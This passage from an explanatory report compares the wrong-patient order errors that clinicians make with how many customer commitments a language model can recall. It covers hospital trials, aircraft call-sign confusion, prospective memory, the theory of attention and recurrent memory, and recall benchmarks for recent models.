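None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. But as the last column shows, clinicians who could open four records often didn't, which made it harder for the trial to detect an effect. The emergency departments are the most informative setting because clinicians there had several records open in about two thirds of sessions. Even there, the confidence interval allows for about 20% more errors in the group that could open four records. If all the increase came from sessions with several records open, errors in those sessions would be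 roughly 30% higher. So the trial rules out a large effect of having several records open, but not a modest one.

A bigger problem for our purposes is that the trial varied the number of records on the screen, not the number of patients the clinician was looking after. An emergency doctor with one record open may still have eight people waiting. The outpatient rate was less than a twentieth of the inpatient rate, as we would expect if load mattered, since clinic doctors usually see one patient at a time. But this is weak evidence, because clinics and wards differ in so many other ways.

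*Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians* (Lou, Lew and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring load. The study covered 75,546 working days of 3,239 clinicians at 14 hospitals and counted the patients for whom each clinician signed a note that day. After adjustment for the number of ordering sessions and other factors, clinicians with ten patients were no more likely to make a wrong-patient error than clinicians with three (odds ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.08). The odds of an error were 2.65 times as high with 39 ordering sessions a day as with 6, presumably because each session is another chance to make one. The odds were 10% higher with 61 text messages than with none.

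This is the best workplace evidence on load here, and it shows no increase in mix-ups, but it isn't conclusive. Hospitals may give more patients to clinicians who can cope or whose patients are simpler, and Lou and colleagues couldn't adjust for how complicated the patients were. Overloaded clinicians may also notice fewer of their own mistakes, which would lower the count. A separate analysis of prescribing errors of all kinds among emergency physicians also found no effect of workload. It did find more errors with interruptions and multitasking, and fewer among physicians who scored higher on a test of working memory.

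The US guidance has since dropped the one-record recommendation. *Association between limiting the number of open records in a tele-critical care setting* (Udeh, Canfield and Briskin, 2021) also found no significant benefit from a limit. Weatherford and colleagues report that limits led clinicians to use risky workarounds, such as borrowing a colleague's login or giving orders verbally.

### Making patients harder to confuse

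Measures that make clinicians check who the patient is, or that make patients easier to tell apart, have done better. In the second part of their 2013 study, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups. The first group ordered as usual. The second saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age and had to confirm it with one click. The third couldn't use the order screen until they had typed in the patient's initials, gender and age, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. The click, which is easy to make without reading the alert, reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%. Typing in the patient's details reduced them by 40%.

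*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a similar drop of 35% over eight weeks, without a randomised comparison. Typing the details took about 4 to 7 seconds per session. At the error rate in the New York emergency departments, a 40% reduction would take nearly three hours of clinicians' time per error prevented, and clinicians would have caught these particular errors themselves within minutes. The case for re-entry therefore depends on whether it also prevents errors that nobody catches. A software agent can repeat a customer's name before each action in very little time.

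Newborns are a good test of how similar names affect mix-ups, because hospitals have to label many of them before they are named. The intensive care unit at Montefiore, a New York hospital system, used to label these patients Babyboy or Babygirl, then switched to names based on the mother's, such as Wendysgirl. HuffPost's *Avoiding baby boy on hospital IDs may reduce errors* reports that wrong-patient events fell from 59.5 to 37.9 per 100,000 orders, while the number of babies hardly changed (1,115 before and 1,067 after). Those rates work out to about 94 events before the switch and 54 after. Load is hard to see as the explanation for this drop, but the study compared one year with the next, so something else may have changed too, and the confidence interval is wide.

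Twins remained a problem because the new system gave them names like 1Judysboy and 2Judysboy. In six New York intensive care units that used distinctive names, the mix-up rate was 66.0 per 100,000 orders for twins and other multiples and 41.7 for single babies. Confusion between siblings accounted for 29.9 of the 66.0. The other 36.1 came from confusion with unrelated babies, which was about as common as it was for single babies. A twin in the same unit evidently adds a risk that another unrelated baby doesn't. Similarly, in Bays's data on visual memory, the items closest to the target were the most likely to replace it.

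Photographs seem to help with patients older than newborns. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that the odds of a retract-and-reorder event at a children's hospital system were 40% lower when the record included a photo. Newborns look too much alike for this, so a trial that Montefiore Einstein describes will give each baby a memorable symbol, such as a lion or a rainbow. The trial was still recruiting in March 2026, according to the trial listing site DecenTrialz.

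| Change | Evidence | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One open record instead of up to four | Randomised trial | 1.03 (0.90 to 1.20) |
| Click to confirm the patient | Randomised trial | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Type in the patient's initials, gender and age | Randomised trial | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) |
| Distinctive names for newborns | Before and after | 0.64 (0.42 to 0.97) |

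An odds ratio below one means fewer errors with the change. Nobody compared all four changes in the same hospital, so their exact order is uncertain. Still, the table gives a shop that wants fewer mix-ups a reason to work on how its assistant identifies customers before limiting how many it serves.

### Similar call signs

Air traffic controllers have the same problem with aircraft. A controller talks to many crews on one radio frequency and addresses each by its call sign, usually the airline's name and a number. If the controller clears flight 6837 to climb and the crew of 6887 answers, the wrong aircraft may climb.

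Cardosi (2010), in *Similar Call Signs*, reports that pilots answer 1% of controllers' transmissions with a different call sign from the one the controller used. This happens about once every 40 minutes on a control tower's frequency. Pilots and controllers correct only about half of these discrepancies, though they very rarely lead to harm. The rate of mix-ups between aircraft is at most 1%, because that figure includes cases where the right crew answered but the pilot or controller misspoke.

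Similarity appears to matter a great deal here too. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Aircraft Call Sign Confusion Evaluation Safety Study* (2000) collected 482 reports from 1997, of which 45% involved actual confusion and the rest only the potential for it. Two thirds involved call signs of the same airline, and 84% involved call signs with only numbers after the airline's name. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how common such call signs are. Cardosi cites a later British study in which call signs with only numbers made up 65% of flights and 81% of confusion reports, while those with two letters made up 14% of flights and 4% of reports. Per flight, the all-number call signs appeared in reports more than four times as often as those with two letters. Reporting was patchy, however, and the Civil Aviation Authority notes that both the airline and air traffic control reported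 only 1% of the incidents in its database. None of these figures measures how confusion grows with the number of aircraft on a frequency.

### Intentions that have to wait

The hospital measure can't detect when a doctor means to order a blood test after lunch and forgets, because there is no order to retract. This kind of forgetting is a failure of prospective memory. Psychologists usually distinguish event-based intentions, such as giving a colleague a message when you see her, from time-based ones, such as phoning the bank at three. Amara's refund is event-based, because it falls due when her coat arrives. Checking on Wednesday evening whether Chloe has confirmed her address is time-based. Time-based intentions are often harder to remember, since nothing happens at three o'clock to remind you of the bank. But an event only helps if the person notices it and connects it with the intention.

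In 2000, Peter Rendell and Fergus Craik introduced Virtual Week, a board game that tests both kinds. Each trip around the board is one day. Players roll a die, move a token past the hours of the day and make small decisions, such as what to have for breakfast. They also have to remember ten tasks a day, and stop to announce each one when it falls due. Some tasks recur daily, like taking medicine with breakfast, and others come up once, like returning a book when they visit the library. Two depend on a real clock instead of the time on the board.

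People tend to do better on the daily tasks than on the one-off ones. Older adults did worse than younger adults in the game, but better when Rendell and Craik had both groups do similar tasks during a week of their normal lives. Psychologists disagree about why, and suggestions include steadier routines and stronger motivation. A score in the game is therefore a poor guide to how well somebody keeps promises at home. Because the standard version always has ten tasks a day, it also doesn't show how forgetting increases with the number of tasks.

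Key Dismukes, a psychologist at NASA, studied the problem in airline cockpits. Pilots normally set the wing flaps for take-off before they start to taxi. If there is slush on the taxiway, they may put this off until they reach the runway, to keep slush off the flaps. The usual cue for setting the flaps has then passed, the crew is busy with the radio and other checks, and the cockpit looks much as it does when the job is done. Experienced crews have tried to take off with the flaps still up, sometimes with fatal results. When Dismukes and colleagues went through pilots' incident reports for memory failures, nearly all of those they found were failures to carry out an intention. (Pilots rarely forget how to set flaps, and might not file a report if they did.)

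Dismukes argued that an interruption requires a new intention, to go back to the first task, and that people seldom form this intention deliberately. In experiments by Dismukes and Rahul Dodhia, people interrupted partway through a set of questions often went straight on to the next set. They returned to the unfinished set more often if they had a few seconds' pause before the interruption or a reminder after it ended. Lou and colleagues suggest a similar cue for hospitals, such as a sticky note that shows where a paused task stands.

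Most people at work already rely on such aids. A computer stores the drug lists for a doctor's ten patients, and a nurse can scan a wristband before giving a drug. Pilots have checklists and a second pilot, and air traffic controllers have a strip or a screen label for each flight. They also have years of training. The flat line between three and ten patients could therefore mean the records work well, and it doesn't contradict the steep rise in swaps when people in a laboratory have to remember eight discs unaided. An assistant that looks up each promise in an order database has some of the same help, while one that relies on a long conversation must find the right promise among all the others each time.

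## Mathematical limits on holding many pairings

When a model looks up Chloe's promise in a long conversation, every other customer's promise competes with hers for attention. The formula that turns scores into weights shows how this competition grows with each new customer, and how much higher the right promise must score to outweigh the rest.

### One lookup among many

Suppose the context holds *n* promises with one key each. The right key scores *s* + *D*, and each of its *n* − 1 rivals scores *s*, so *D* is the gap between them. The weight on the right promise is then

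*w* = exp(*s* + *D*) / [exp(*s* + *D*) + (*n* − 1) exp(*s*)] = 1 / [1 + (*n* − 1) exp(−*D*)].

The *s* cancels, so only the gap and the number of rivals matter. With a gap of 3, the right promise gets 95% of the weight against one rival and 17% against 99. Rearranging the formula gives the gap that a particular weight requires:

*D* = ln(*n* − 1) + ln[*w* / (1 − *w*)].

Putting 99% of the weight on one promise out of 100 takes a gap of about 9.2, because both terms equal ln 99, or about 4.6. Ten promises require a gap of 6.8, and a thousand require 11.5. Ten times as many promises therefore add only about 2.3 to the required gap, which isn't much of an obstacle if the keys are easy to tell apart.

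Similar customers are a bigger problem. A score is the dot product of the query and a key, which is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions. Suppose all keys have the same length and the query points exactly along Chloe's key. A rival's score is then Chloe's score times the cosine of the angle between their keys, which is 0 for keys at right angles and 1 for identical ones. If Chloe's key scores 9.2 and all 99 rivals' keys are at right angles to it, her promise gets 99% of the weight. If every rival's key has a cosine of 0.5 with hers, the gap between her score and theirs halves to 4.6 and her weight drops to 50%. If only Ben's key resembles hers, with a cosine of 0.9, her promise gets 71% of the weight, Ben's gets 28%, and the other 98 customers' promises share about 1%.

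*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by treating attention as an associative memory, which recalls a stored pattern from a partial or noisy cue. The retrieval error falls exponentially as a pattern gets further from the other stored patterns, and the number of random patterns the memory can store grows exponentially with the length of the lists. But when patterns are close together, the lookup settles near their average, as *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Customers' names and orders aren't random patterns, although a trained model may learn keys that exaggerate small differences between them.

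A low weight can still produce the right answer. At 50%, Chloe's promise has 99 times the weight of any other customer's, so it easily wins if every customer has a different discount. If the other 99 customers all have the same discount and it differs from Chloe's, their weights add up to 50% and the result is a tie.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that attention must spread out as the number of entries grows. If *δ* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, no entry among *n* can get more than exp(*δ*)/*n* of the weight. In a transformer with a finite vocabulary and fixed parameters, *δ* is always bounded, so every lookup spreads out once there are enough entries. The researchers also trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at those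 sizes but spread out as they kept doubling the number of items.

Only measured recall curves, not the theorem, can show how many promises a particular deployed model can handle. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in two of Google's Gemma models as they read about 4,000 tokens of code. Across all the attention heads (the separate lookups within each layer), the spread averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. A spread of 5.8 allows at most 77% of the weight on one of 100 entries. But the widest spreads were 14.8 and 32.7, and even a spread of 14.8 would allow 99% of the weight on one entry among more than 26,000. The widest spreads may be more relevant than the averages, because many heads probably don't look up facts at all. The entries are also tokens, and one promise may take up 20 or more of them.

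Making the scores more extreme has drawbacks. Veličković and colleagues show that sharp attention requires large parameters, and argue that forcing them to be large promotes overfitting and makes the wrong item more likely to get the top score. When that happens, sharper attention puts more weight on the wrong customer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) instead replaces the weighting formula with one that can give low-scoring entries zero weight. Once the score gap is large enough, adding more such entries takes no weight from the right one. This helps with customers who look nothing like Chloe, but not with Ben, who resembles her.

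### Memory of a fixed size

Attention stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the conversation. Recurrent models, such as Mamba, process text in order and update a fixed-size block of numbers called the state. Because the state doesn't grow, these models need less computing to run on long texts, but they can hold only a limited number of pairings.

For example, suppose a model has a 10-bit state and must track six customers, each with one of four possible discounts. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to assign the discounts but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, so some assignments must lead to the same state, and the model can't tell those apart. However it uses its state, it can recall all six discounts correctly for at most a quarter of the assignments.

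*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to show that a recurrent model can't reliably copy a random string that contains more information than its state can hold. It also proves that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings. The transformer finds the last few tokens it wrote in the original string and outputs the token that came next. This method can fail if the same few tokens occur twice in the original, because the transformer may continue from the wrong place.

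Associative recall is closer to the shop's problem. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which a model reads pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and then has to give the right number for several of the letters. Attention solved the task at every text length tested with the same small network width. Gated convolutions, an attention-free design, needed a width at least equal to the length of the text. The same weakness showed up in ordinary writing, where 82% of the gap in prediction quality between the two designs came from the 6.4% of tokens in word pairs that had already appeared in the text and were rare in the training data.

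A follow-up paper, *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024), proved that any recurrent model needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text to solve this task. Training can't remove this limit. Attention has the same requirement and meets it by storing more as the text gets longer.

Real recurrent states can be large enough that storage isn't the immediate problem. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that even 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found that small recurrent models could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, with accuracy falling gradually beyond that. A single layer of the size used in their language models, trained specifically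 for recall, correctly recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

Ordinary language-model training left much of this capacity unused. When Lindqvist and Orvieto had models predict each token of a repeated 2,048-token passage, a standard attention model was right 95% of the time and a recurrent one 56%. After extra training on copying, the recurrent model reached 99.8% on passages twice as long. Its earlier errors were therefore not due to a lack of storage, and the theorem alone would be a poor guide to how many customers a deployed recurrent model can serve.

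Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers. In Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters, groups of three recurrent layers alternate with single attention layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the model's recurrent layers stores about 1 megabyte, compared with 128 megabytes for a common type of attention layer after 32,000 tokens. The attention layers can still look up an exact entry from far back in the text, but the memory they need keeps growing as the text gets longer, so a hybrid reduces this storage but doesn't eliminate it.

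Hybrids can also do things that neither design can do alone, according to a proof by Merrill and colleagues. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes one such ability, *state-based recall*, in which a series of updates determines which entry to look up. For example, the shop might pass a "customer of the day" badge from person to person and then ask what it owes the current holder. The recurrent layers can track who has the badge while attention finds the promise.

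On a standard set of long-context tests, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for the closely matched transformer Olmo 3. When both models used the same method to extend their context, the hybrid's lead shrank to 6 points, and at 4,000 tokens the transformer scored higher. Most of Olmo 3's attention layers cover only a limited window of recent text, so this comparison doesn't show that hybrids beat a model with full attention in every layer.

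*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that hybrids have a larger advantage on a recall task in which the important tokens tend to come near the end. A hybrid can solve the task with a short attention window, while a pure transformer needs working memory proportional to the length of the text. An assistant can't assume that the important tokens will come near the end, because a promise due today may be the oldest one in the conversation.

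### Pairings that change

So far each promise has stayed the same. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes into four levels of difficulty, which look like this in the shop:

| Kind of change | Example | What the model has to use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written once | Ben gets 15% | The only entry about Ben |
| Overwritten | Ben's discount is now 10% | The latest entry about Ben |
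| Adjusted | Add 5 points to Ben's discount | Ben's last stated discount and every adjustment since |
| Swapped | Ben and Chloe exchange discounts | Every relevant swap, in the right order |

Lookup is enough for the first two, provided the model picks the latest entry. Adjustments require arithmetic, but the order of the additions doesn't matter, so a model can add them all at once. Swaps are harder, partly because their order does matter. If Ben and Chloe exchange discounts and then Chloe and Amara do, Amara ends up with Ben's original discount. A search for entries about Ben would miss the second exchange because it doesn't name him. If the same exchanges happen in the reverse order, Chloe ends up with Ben's original discount.

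A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't work through an arbitrarily long list of swaps one at a time before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can handle. Tracking arbitrary swaps among five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If it is larger, no transformer that answers immediately can track the swaps correctly for lists of every length.

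This difficulty arises once there are five customers, and from then on it depends on the length of the log. With four or fewer, an idealised transformer can find the answer in a fixed number of layers. An agent with five promises and a thousand changes may therefore face a harder problem than one with a thousand promises that never change.

Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit. If the model notes who has which discount after each swap, it can read that note before working out the next one, so each step is easy. How much this helps depends on the number of steps, as Merrill and Sabharwal show:

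- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track any system with a fixed, finite number of states, including the swaps.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These positive results use an idealised form of attention and slightly modified layers. They also show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

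The benchmark that accompanies the four-level hierarchy tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well when entries were written once or overwritten, but on adjustments and swaps they fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The theory correctly predicts the difficulty with swaps, but not with adjustments, which an idealised transformer could handle. Smaller models' results also depended heavily on how the same problem was written, which the theory doesn't predict. The theorems are therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for forecasting a score. For an actual shop, it is safer to have ordinary software apply each change and give the model the current list, much like the snapshots in Guo and colleagues' tests.

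### From one promise to fifty

Suppose an assistant has 50 promises to keep and gets each one right 99% of the time. How often does it get all 50 right? Ravulapalli and Chadha give bounds that hold however the errors are related. If *p*ⱼ is the chance of getting promise *j* right, then

max[0, 1 − Σⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)] ≤ P(all right) ≤ minⱼ *p*ⱼ.

The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one promise goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The upper bound holds because the assistant can't get every promise right more often than it gets the least reliable one right. With 50 promises, each with a 99% chance of being right, the lower bound is 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 50% and the upper bound is 99%. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%.

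The range comes from how the errors are spread across days. Suppose the assistant handles all 50 promises on each of 100 days, and each promise goes wrong on exactly one day, for a total of 50 errors. The number of error-free days is 50 if every error falls on a different day and 99 if they all fall on the same day. The shop lets down the same number of customers either way, so it should track the total number of errors as well as the share of error-free days.

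| Promises, each 99% reliable | Lower bound | If errors are independent | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |
| 200 | 0% | 13.4% | 99% |

Errors in a real agent are unlikely to be independent. An outdated customer list could cause errors in many promises at once, which would leave more days free of errors than the middle column shows. Swaps can also produce errors in pairs, as when Ben gets Chloe's discount and Chloe gets Ben's. If the 50 customers formed 25 fixed pairs, and each pair swapped independently 1% of the time, all 50 promises would be correct 78% of the time.

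A high average can hide errors that all fall on one customer. If the assistant always gets 49 promises right but gets the fiftieth right only half the time, its average is still 99%, but it gets all 50 right only half the time. A test that checks one randomly chosen promise per conversation can't distinguish this from a 1% error rate for every customer unless it records which promises fail.

If each of 50 promises fails no more than 0.02% of the time, all 50 will come out right at least 99% of the time. If the failures were independent, the allowed failure rate would be only slightly higher. Showing that an agent meets this requirement takes far more test episodes than showing 99% reliability on each promise.

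These bounds assume nothing about how the agent works, so they apply directly to a deployed agent, unlike the theorems about transformers and recurrent models. But they need realistic values for the individual reliabilities. An assistant that gets a promise right 99% of the time when it is the only promise in the context may do worse when there are 49 others, or after its own earlier mistakes have entered the conversation. It could also recall the right promise and still carry out the wrong action. The most direct check is to have the agent carry out all 50 promises in one episode, repeat the episode many times, and count how often every customer gets what the shop owes them.

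## Measured capacity in language and vision models

The calculation for 50 promises needs a measurement of how often a model finds the right pairing when others are in the context. Researchers have plotted recall against the number of pairings mostly for small models, which take little compute to run thousands of times. Most figures for the largest commercial models come from the companies that make them, and the usual tests lengthen the text without adding items.

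### Recalling one obligation out of many

Ravulapalli and Chadha's task is deliberately simple. A model reads a list of *K* entities and their obligations, followed by a phrase such as "The task for Ben is:", and has to recall the named entity's obligation. The researchers check which of 25 possible obligations the model rates as the most likely next word, so a random guess is right 4% of the time. The model doesn't have to act or keep track of changes.

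To compare models, they rescale recall:

*r*(*K*) = [*p*(*K*) − *b*] / [*p*(1) − *b*]

Here *p*(*K*) is the share of correct answers with *K* pairs, and *b* is the 4% expected by chance. The score *r* is 1 with a single pair and 0 when the model does no better than chance. *K*₅₀ is the number of pairs at which a smooth curve fitted to these scores falls to one half. A model that gets 96% right with one pair gets 50% right at *K*₅₀.

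That standard is low. A model that can identify which obligations are on the list, but not whose they are, can pick one at random and be right 50% of the time with two pairs and 33% of the time with three. A capacity of two therefore requires no binding, and a capacity of three requires very little.

The researchers measured full curves for twelve models with up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network), using lists of up to 64 pairs. Capacity increased with size roughly as

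*K*₅₀ = *c* *N*^0.82,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant. Doubling a model's size therefore raises its capacity by about 77%. Working back from the published figures, the line passes through about 11 pairs at 1 billion parameters and 27 at 3 billion.

The exponent is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 1.25, and the fit uses only eleven models from four families. The fit excludes a twelfth model, OLMo-2-1B, because it was still above its midpoint at 64 pairs. The fitted line predicts that a model of its size would reach the midpoint at fewer than 20 pairs. The general trend is better supported than the formula, because a different summary of the curves that includes all twelve models also shows recall improving with size.

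A shop also needs recall well above the midpoint. In the fitted curves,

*r*(*K*) = 1 / [1 + (*K*/*K*₅₀)^*β*],

where *β* sets how steeply recall falls. If *β* is 1, the model keeps 90% of its single-pair performance only up to one ninth of *K*₅₀, or three pairs for a model with a capacity of 27. Across the models, *β* ranged from 0.5 to 1.8, and it tended to be lower in models with a higher capacity. A model with an impressive midpoint may therefore start making mistakes quite early. (The fitted curves are least reliable at very low loads, so the figure of three is only a rough guide.)

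### From three pairs to twenty-four

An earlier, coarser set of measurements covers 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters and records the smallest tested load at which each model's recall falls below the midpoint. One tiny model got only 7% right with a single pair, so Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded it. The other 29 ranged from 3 to 24, the highest value the test could register.

| Models | Parameters | Measured capacity |
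| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 410 million, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion | 3, 10, at least 24, 16 |
| OLMo-2 at four stages of training | 7 billion | 16 at every stage |

The Pythia models hardly improved as they got 29 times larger. Extending the trend from the smaller models would predict more than 80 pairs for a 12-billion-parameter model, but Pythia's reached 4. The date of a model's design seems to matter more than its size here, since the median was 3 pairs for designs from before 2023 and 16 for later ones. But the older OPT-6.7B reached 24, and the newer OLMoE reached only 6. Among the models with full curves, the researchers found no effect of newer design after accounting for size, but that comparison included only three newer models and could easily have missed an effect.

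The two sets of measurements also differ for individual models. OPT-1.3B has a capacity of 10 in the coarse set and 38 on the full curve. An error that large would matter a lot to anyone choosing a model by its capacity.

Small networks can learn to do better than the line predicts. A transformer with 5 million parameters, trained only on this task, handled 3.7 pairs, whereas the line predicts 0.14 for its size. The 26-fold difference means little, because the two figures use different definitions and a capacity below one pair makes no sense. Still, the result suggests that a low score in a general-purpose model can reflect its training rather than a limit of the transformer design. In the runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs required four to six times as much training.

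### What filler does

Ravulapalli and Chadha also gave eight models a list of eight pairs and varied the amount of unrelated text before the question. Without this filler, the models recalled between 27% and 96% of the obligations, with a median of 54%. With 256 tokens of filler (well under a page), they recalled between 10% and 31%, with a median of 20%. Picking at random from the eight listed obligations would give 12.5%. The models that did best without filler didn't consistently hold up best as the filler grew, so a test without filler is a poor guide to performance in a long conversation.

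Filler lowers recall even when there is only one pair and nothing to mix up. Across the twelve models with full curves, 256 tokens of filler removed a median of about 14% of single-pair recall, ranging from under 2% to 54%. This explains why filler appears to halve capacity by one calculation and leave it almost unchanged by another. Suppose a model gets 96% right with one pair, and filler reduces that to 73%. The midpoint is 50% if calculated from the original score, but 38.5% if calculated from the reduced one. As load increases, recall reaches 50% before 38.5%, so the first calculation gives a lower capacity even if filler does no extra damage at high loads. A shop can avoid the ambiguity by choosing the recall it needs, such as 99%, and recording which combinations of load and text length achieve it.

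The experiment doesn't fully separate load from length, because a list of 64 pairs is longer than a list of eight and puts most entries further from the question. Ravulapalli and Chadha suggest repeating it with the total length and the position of the right entry held constant. They also found the size formula after looking at the data, so it needs a new test. Recall on artificial lists may not match recall in real work. They cite earlier research in which scores for finding a planted item in a long text didn't reliably predict performance on more practical long-text tasks.

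### Lost, or still there but out of reach

When a model gives the wrong obligation for Ben, it may no longer hold the right one in any usable form, or it may hold it but fail to retrieve it. Ravulapalli and Chadha prove that recall scores alone can't distinguish the two. Let *s* be the chance that the model still has the pairing and *a* the chance that it can get at a pairing it still has. If either step fails, it guesses. Recall is then

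*p* = *b* + (1 − *b*) *s* *a*.

Only the product *s* × *a* affects the score. Suppose a model recalls 52% of obligations and chance is 4%, so that the product is 0.5. The model might have lost half the pairings and be able to retrieve the rest, or it might have kept them all and be able to retrieve only half. This ambiguity exists at every load and with any amount of filler, so a more detailed curve doesn't resolve it.

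If the pairing is gone, the agent needs to look it up again in a record outside the network, but if it is intact and only hard to reach, a clearer label or a reminder near the question may be enough. Karim and colleagues' probe results suggest that this second problem is common, at least in Qwen2.5-3B.

Probing a model's activations at the wrong token can also mislead. In a list entry such as "Ben: sweep", a transformer processes "Ben" before "sweep", so the activation at "Ben" can't contain the obligation. Probes there recovered the obligation no better than chance, while probes at the question recovered it 51 to 86% of the time in five models. The activation at "Ben" might still serve as an address that helps the model find "sweep" later, so a failed probe there doesn't show that the binding is gone. To find out which activations the model uses, researchers have to change them and see how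 the answer changes.

### When the values keep changing

A shop's records also contain old values. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, borrowed a method from psychology to test how old values affect models' recall of the latest ones. They gave models a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer", with between 3 and 400 values for each of 46 categories, and then asked for the latest value in each category. Psychologists use the term "proactive interference" for the disruption of memory for newer material by older material.

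Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly, by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of values doubled. It generally fell more slowly in larger models. When all of a category's values came in one block, accuracy instead stayed near perfect up to a certain number of values, which differed between models. Beyond that number, accuracy dropped abruptly to near zero, so a developer who tested a model just below it would see no warning.

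A longer stream also means a longer text, so the researchers ran another version in which the stream always had 46 categories, each with the same number of values, and only the number of categories the model had to report changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two, and right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. This is strong evidence that load matters apart from length, though the longer answers may have contributed, since the model also reads the values it has already written as it produces the next. Asking an assistant about one customer at a time therefore looks safer than asking it to list its commitments to all of them.

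Wang and Sun also made the values longer by running several words together. Going from one word to ten brought every model's accuracy below 40%. They compare this to people's difficulty in remembering long words, and argue that the same limited resource causes all of these declines. But much of the effect of length could come from having more words to get wrong. A model that gets each word right 90% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

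Telling the models to forget the old values helped little, with a gain of under 10 percentage points at 100 values per category, and errors began to cluster around the values just before the instruction. It helped more to insert a fake exchange into the stream, in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant replied, as if that task were over. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values per category as it did with 30 to 45 without it. But the exchange works by making the model give less weight to everything before it, which in a shop would include promises that are still open. Step-by-step reasoning didn't improve results in three of four comparisons. These tests ended in May 2025, and newer reasoning models may do better.

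### First values and last values

Chattaraj and Raj used a similar stream but asked some questions about the first value in each category and others about the latest. All 39 models with complete results did better on the first value. Their average accuracy on the first value was 96% with 50 values per category and 25% with 300. On the latest value, it fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300.

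The gap between scores for first and latest values varied widely across models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170. A strong bias toward old values is evidently not inherent to transformers. The averages are safer to rely on than results for single models, some of which look odd. A small Llama model, for instance, recalled no first values at the lowest load and 76% at the highest.

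Wang and Sun found that larger models were better at recalling the latest value. Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship between size and recall of the latest value, although size did predict recall of the first value. Their sample contained more models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which may have made the comparison between sizes less clear. Neither study found that a longer maximum context helped.

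The models Chattaraj and Raj tested almost never gave a value from another category, so these curves show how fast an assistant might lose track of Ben's current discount but are little help in estimating how often it would give that discount to Chloe. The customer might get no warning of either error, because more than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

### Several near-identical targets

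Multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) is the test that laboratories most often report for their newest models. The model reads a very long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about a particular animal, and gets a different reply each time. It then has to reproduce one of those replies, such as the third. Google DeepMind describes the task as counting instances of a text and reproducing the right one. The test has versions with two, four and eight replies to the same request.

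OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) give these scores for eight targets:

| Model | Laboratory reporting | Length in tokens | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 256,000 to 512,000 | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% |
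| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | 128,000 (average) | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Google DeepMind | 128,000 (average) | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google DeepMind | 128,000 (average) | 91.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Google DeepMind | 128,000 (average) | 81.5% |

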